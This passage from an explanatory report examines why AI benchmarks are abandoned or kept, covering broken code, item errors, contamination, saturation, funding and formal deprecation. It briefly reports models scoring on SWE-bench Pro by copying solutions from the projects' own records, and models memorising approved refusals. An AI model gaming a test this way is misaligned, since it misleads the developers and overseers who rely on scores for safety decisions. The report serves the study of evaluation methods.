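Twelve of the 24 benchmarks with code failed at first, usually because of mismatched software versions or file locations that didn't exist on the tester's computer. The testers got nine of them working within the four-hour limit. At the cost model's $120,000 salary, four hours of an engineer's time costs about $230, so repairing all nine would cost at most about $2,100.

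Those repairs only got the example scripts running once, and the next software update could break them again. Chu and colleagues also warn that when users repair a benchmark differently, the scores they publish may not be comparable. A single maintained copy would prevent this, so even cheap repairs are worth paying for centrally.

It is less clear that neglect drives users away. Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the benchmarks' citation rates and any of several measures of maintenance, including how often the authors updated the code and how quickly they answered questions. Benchmarks with working code did get more citations than those with no accessible code. Citation rates also had a correlation of 0.71 with the best-known author's h-index, a common measure of how much researchers cite someone's work.

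This is only weak evidence against the idea that users leave when upkeep stops. Researchers often cite benchmarks they don't run, and none of the 31 was more than two years old when the study period ended. A longer study might find that neglect matters more as benchmarks age.

*BetterBench* also suggests that a benchmark's popularity doesn't depend on good upkeep. It scores 24 AI benchmarks, most of them not about safety, on 46 criteria from 0 to 15, with an average of 10 counting as reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 9.6 for maintenance and only 6.2 for implementation, which includes working code. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy way to reproduce their original results. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had the lowest overall score, yet the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini all reported results on it.

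Poor maintenance may therefore do most of its harm while a benchmark is still popular, because uncorrected errors keep producing bad scores until people stop using it.

### Benchmarks that had money

If benchmarks were abandoned mainly for lack of money, those with rich supporters should last. Two well-known capability benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in coding, are useful cases because money was available for both.

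FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of them secret, that take specialists hours or days to solve. The research institute Epoch AI runs it, and OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised corrected scores after a full human review.

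The human review found even more errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. The benchmark needed these corrections despite a large budget for building it and despite expert mathematicians having written and checked the problems before release.

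The repaired Tier 4 was useful for comparing the best models for only about three months. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the tier and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had the staff and money to fix the tier's errors, but the fixes didn't make its problems harder.

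OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to address faults in SWE-bench, a family of tests in which models repair real software. By February 2026, OpenAI considered the repaired version "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had also audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

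The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, soon had the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the software projects' own records.

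OpenAI could have afforded to repair either benchmark, and it had good reason to want accurate tests, since it uses them in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. It chose to abandon both. For SWE-bench Verified, that was at least partly because repairing the scoring code can't undo a model's training on the solutions. For SWE-bench Pro, the main problem was faulty tasks, which maintainers can fix, as Buchanan and colleagues did for Terminal-Bench 2.0. But OpenAI hadn't created SWE-bench Pro and had no duty to maintain it.

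*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already done part of the work for free. It audited the whole benchmark and found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, for example because the scoring code required a name that wasn't in the instructions. The auditor reported this on the benchmark's code page and got no reply. A paid maintainer might have answered, so the missing reply fits the lack-of-money explanation better than OpenAI's decision does.

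Lack of money does not fully explain why benchmarks are abandoned. RobustBench kept its leaderboard open for years on almost no money, while HELM stopped adding new evaluations despite support from its university centre and from companies. Money can pay for a maintainer's time only if the project can find someone who knows the code and wants the job.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks and classed 29 as highly or very highly saturated. They compare the best model's score with the fifth-best and ask whether the gap is large compared with the likely measurement error:

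saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

Saturation scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or above counts as high. Suppose the best model scores 98% on the invented 500-request benchmark that includes the bank message, and the fifth-best scores 95%. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if the test had only √500, or about 22, items. This gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points and a high saturation score of 0.74.

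Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If all 500 items are counted instead, the standard error is only 1.2 points and the saturation is about 0.001, which is very low. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change to their 60 benchmarks, the ranking by saturation stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their category. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The finding that about half of the benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than the ranking.

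Age and secrecy made less difference to saturation than one might expect. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance. The four benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as the public ones, though four is too few for a firm conclusion. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, which suggests that paying for more items could help. However, part of this result comes from the formula itself, because a larger test has a smaller standard error.

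The study shows that people keep reporting scores on saturated benchmarks. Many of its 60 benchmarks qualified because they had appeared in at least five developers' reports. The study left out benchmarks without reasonably current leaderboards, so it doesn't show how often saturation leads to abandonment.

### What money could fix

The causes of abandonment differ in how far a maintenance budget could remove them:

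| Cause | Could money remove it? | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Broken code | Yes, often cheaply | Repairs whenever outside software changes |
| Errors in items or scoring | Mostly | Expert review, then new runs of the models |
| Contamination | Partly | New items, until those leak too |
| Saturation | For a while | Harder items, if anyone can write them |
| An outdated question | No | A different benchmark |
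| Developers don't use it | Rarely | Independent runs on the developers' models |

A maintenance budget would be most useful for fixing broken code and errors, which takes skilled labour that volunteers often don't have time to provide. Writing new items costs much more, because the maintainers have to repeat part of the original work. Models can also catch up quickly with even very hard items, as Tier 4 of FrontierMath shows.

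Keeping a benchmark running does not fix outdated questions. RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, two of the five datasets that developers used most, test a model by having it complete a piece of text. Röttger and colleagues point out that this doesn't reflect how people use chatbots.

Some safety benchmarks are too narrow from the start. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only for risks that researchers had defined in advance. In 79%, the only or main result is the share of passes and failures, regardless of how serious each failure is. If one model writes a clumsy fake bank message and another writes a very convincing one, each counts as one failure. The makers would have to redesign the scoring to distinguish them.

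Safety benchmarks probably go unused most often because developers never adopt them, given how few of the datasets developers chose for their releases. Paying a benchmark's maintainer gives developers little reason to choose it over a famous or private one. Funders can get around this by paying someone else to run the tests. HELM, for example, ran the same five safety benchmarks on every major model. But nobody could afford to do this for all 144 datasets, and most of them probably aren't worth it.

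None of these surveys asked the makers of abandoned benchmarks why they had stopped, so it isn't possible to say what share of cases each cause explains. The evidence does support the narrower claim that lack of money for maintenance leaves benchmarks broken or wrong when they could be fixed fairly cheaply. Lack of maintenance money doesn't explain why most benchmarks never gain users, or why good ones become too easy.

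### The case for retiring old benchmarks

Some researchers would rather retire a failing benchmark than maintain it, and a funder could reasonably agree. In the cost model, three years of maintenance costs $108,000 and a new benchmark costs $100,000. For about the same money, the funder could get suitably difficult questions that no model has seen, about how people use AI now. Maintaining the old benchmark would mostly preserve a test that the best models already pass.

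Keeping an outdated benchmark in use can also do harm. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) argues that such tests give a false picture of what models can do, waste money on useless runs and stop better tests from catching on. Companies have little reason to give up a benchmark that makes their models look good, and the people who built it may want to protect their reputations. OpenAI's withdrawal from the two SWE-bench tests shows that companies sometimes give up benchmarks anyway.

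San Joaquin and colleagues propose a formal process called deprecation, which means telling people to stop using a benchmark, or part of one, for current and future models. They list seven possible grounds:

- The benchmark is saturated.
- The test data is contaminated.
- The mix of items is so unbalanced that a model can score well without the ability being tested.
- Too many answers or labels are wrong.
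- The task no longer matters or is effectively solved.
- The test depends on assumptions that no longer hold.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time.

These are guidelines without fixed thresholds, and the right response also depends on the fault. If a benchmark has leaked items or an unbalanced mix, its maintainers may be able to remove or resample the bad part and publish a new version. If the task itself is obsolete, they should usually retire the whole benchmark. Wrong answers can justify either response. For example, an earlier study found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it analysed but estimated that only about 6.5% of the whole test was faulty, so retiring that one subject could make more sense than retiring all of them.

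Retiring a benchmark starts with a regular review of whether it still works. The reviewers then publish a report explaining their decision, how to interpret old scores and what to use instead. Finally, they put a notice wherever people find the benchmark and contact its most important users directly. If the developers have disappeared, a government agency, an industry group or a public-interest organisation could do this, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office keep a list of retired safety-critical benchmarks. Companies selling models in the EU would then have to update their published documents when a benchmark they had used was retired.

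Replacing a benchmark makes sense when the old one measures the wrong thing, but funding new benchmarks is less convincing as a general policy. Researchers published 59 safety datasets in 2024 alone, so new tests were not scarce, and developers ignored most of the existing ones. Over half of the new datasets also reused older material, so they may have inherited its errors and contamination. Replacements can also need repairs almost as soon as people start to rely on them, as SWE-bench Pro did. If a funder replaces a benchmark every three years without paying for upkeep, nobody will correct the new ones.

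### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

Safety tests also have uses that don't depend on telling the best models apart, such as detecting regressions, where a new version of a model behaves worse than the old one. If every leading chatbot declines 98% of the requests in the invented benchmark, the test can't show which is safest, but it would still clearly show a regression if a developer released an update that declined only 80%.

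It can also detect much smaller changes. With 500 requests, a drop from 98% to 95% is about 2.6 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same scores gave the benchmark a high saturation in the formula from Akhtar and colleagues. A benchmark can therefore count as saturated for ranking models and still detect when a model has become worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, similarly treats a saturated benchmark as potentially useful for coarse filtering but less reliable for fine rankings.

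A contaminated benchmark still has some use as a regression test. If a model has memorised the approved refusals, a high score is weak evidence that it is safe, but a low score is still worrying because the model failed despite having seen the answers.

The other lasting use is to compare models over time, which requires running the same test on old and new models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* charts results for models since GPT-4o. The centre checked its setup by reproducing a published GPT-5.4 score, and it fixed several problems in the shared software it used to run the tests. If everyone had switched to a new benchmark, the chart would have to start again, as happened when HELM replaced its older leaderboards. Faulty tasks distort such a chart less than they distort a claim about a model's exact ability, provided the faults affect every model roughly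 equally. But if newer models have seen more of the answers, the chart will overstate their progress.

When maintainers replace a benchmark, they could run the old and new versions on the same models for a year so that readers can see how the two sets of scores relate. For 20 models at $500 each, the extra runs would cost $10,000. This works only if someone maintains the old version for that year and the models remain available.

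A saturated benchmark also costs less to maintain than one that has to keep challenging the best models, because nobody needs to write harder items. If the maintainers in the cost model keep testing 20 models a year but need only a twentieth of an engineer's time, the annual cost falls from $36,000 to $18,000. Testing fewer models would reduce it further.

Even that isn't worth funding for every old benchmark. A benchmark is useful as a regression test only if it measures something that still matters, and for comparisons over time only if it has a long enough series of reliable scores. Many of the 144 safety datasets meet neither condition. But retiring them properly also takes work, because someone has to review the evidence, publish the reasons, archive the data and answer questions from people who relied on the scores. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that developers plan for retirement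 when they create a benchmark, but they don't say who should pay for it.
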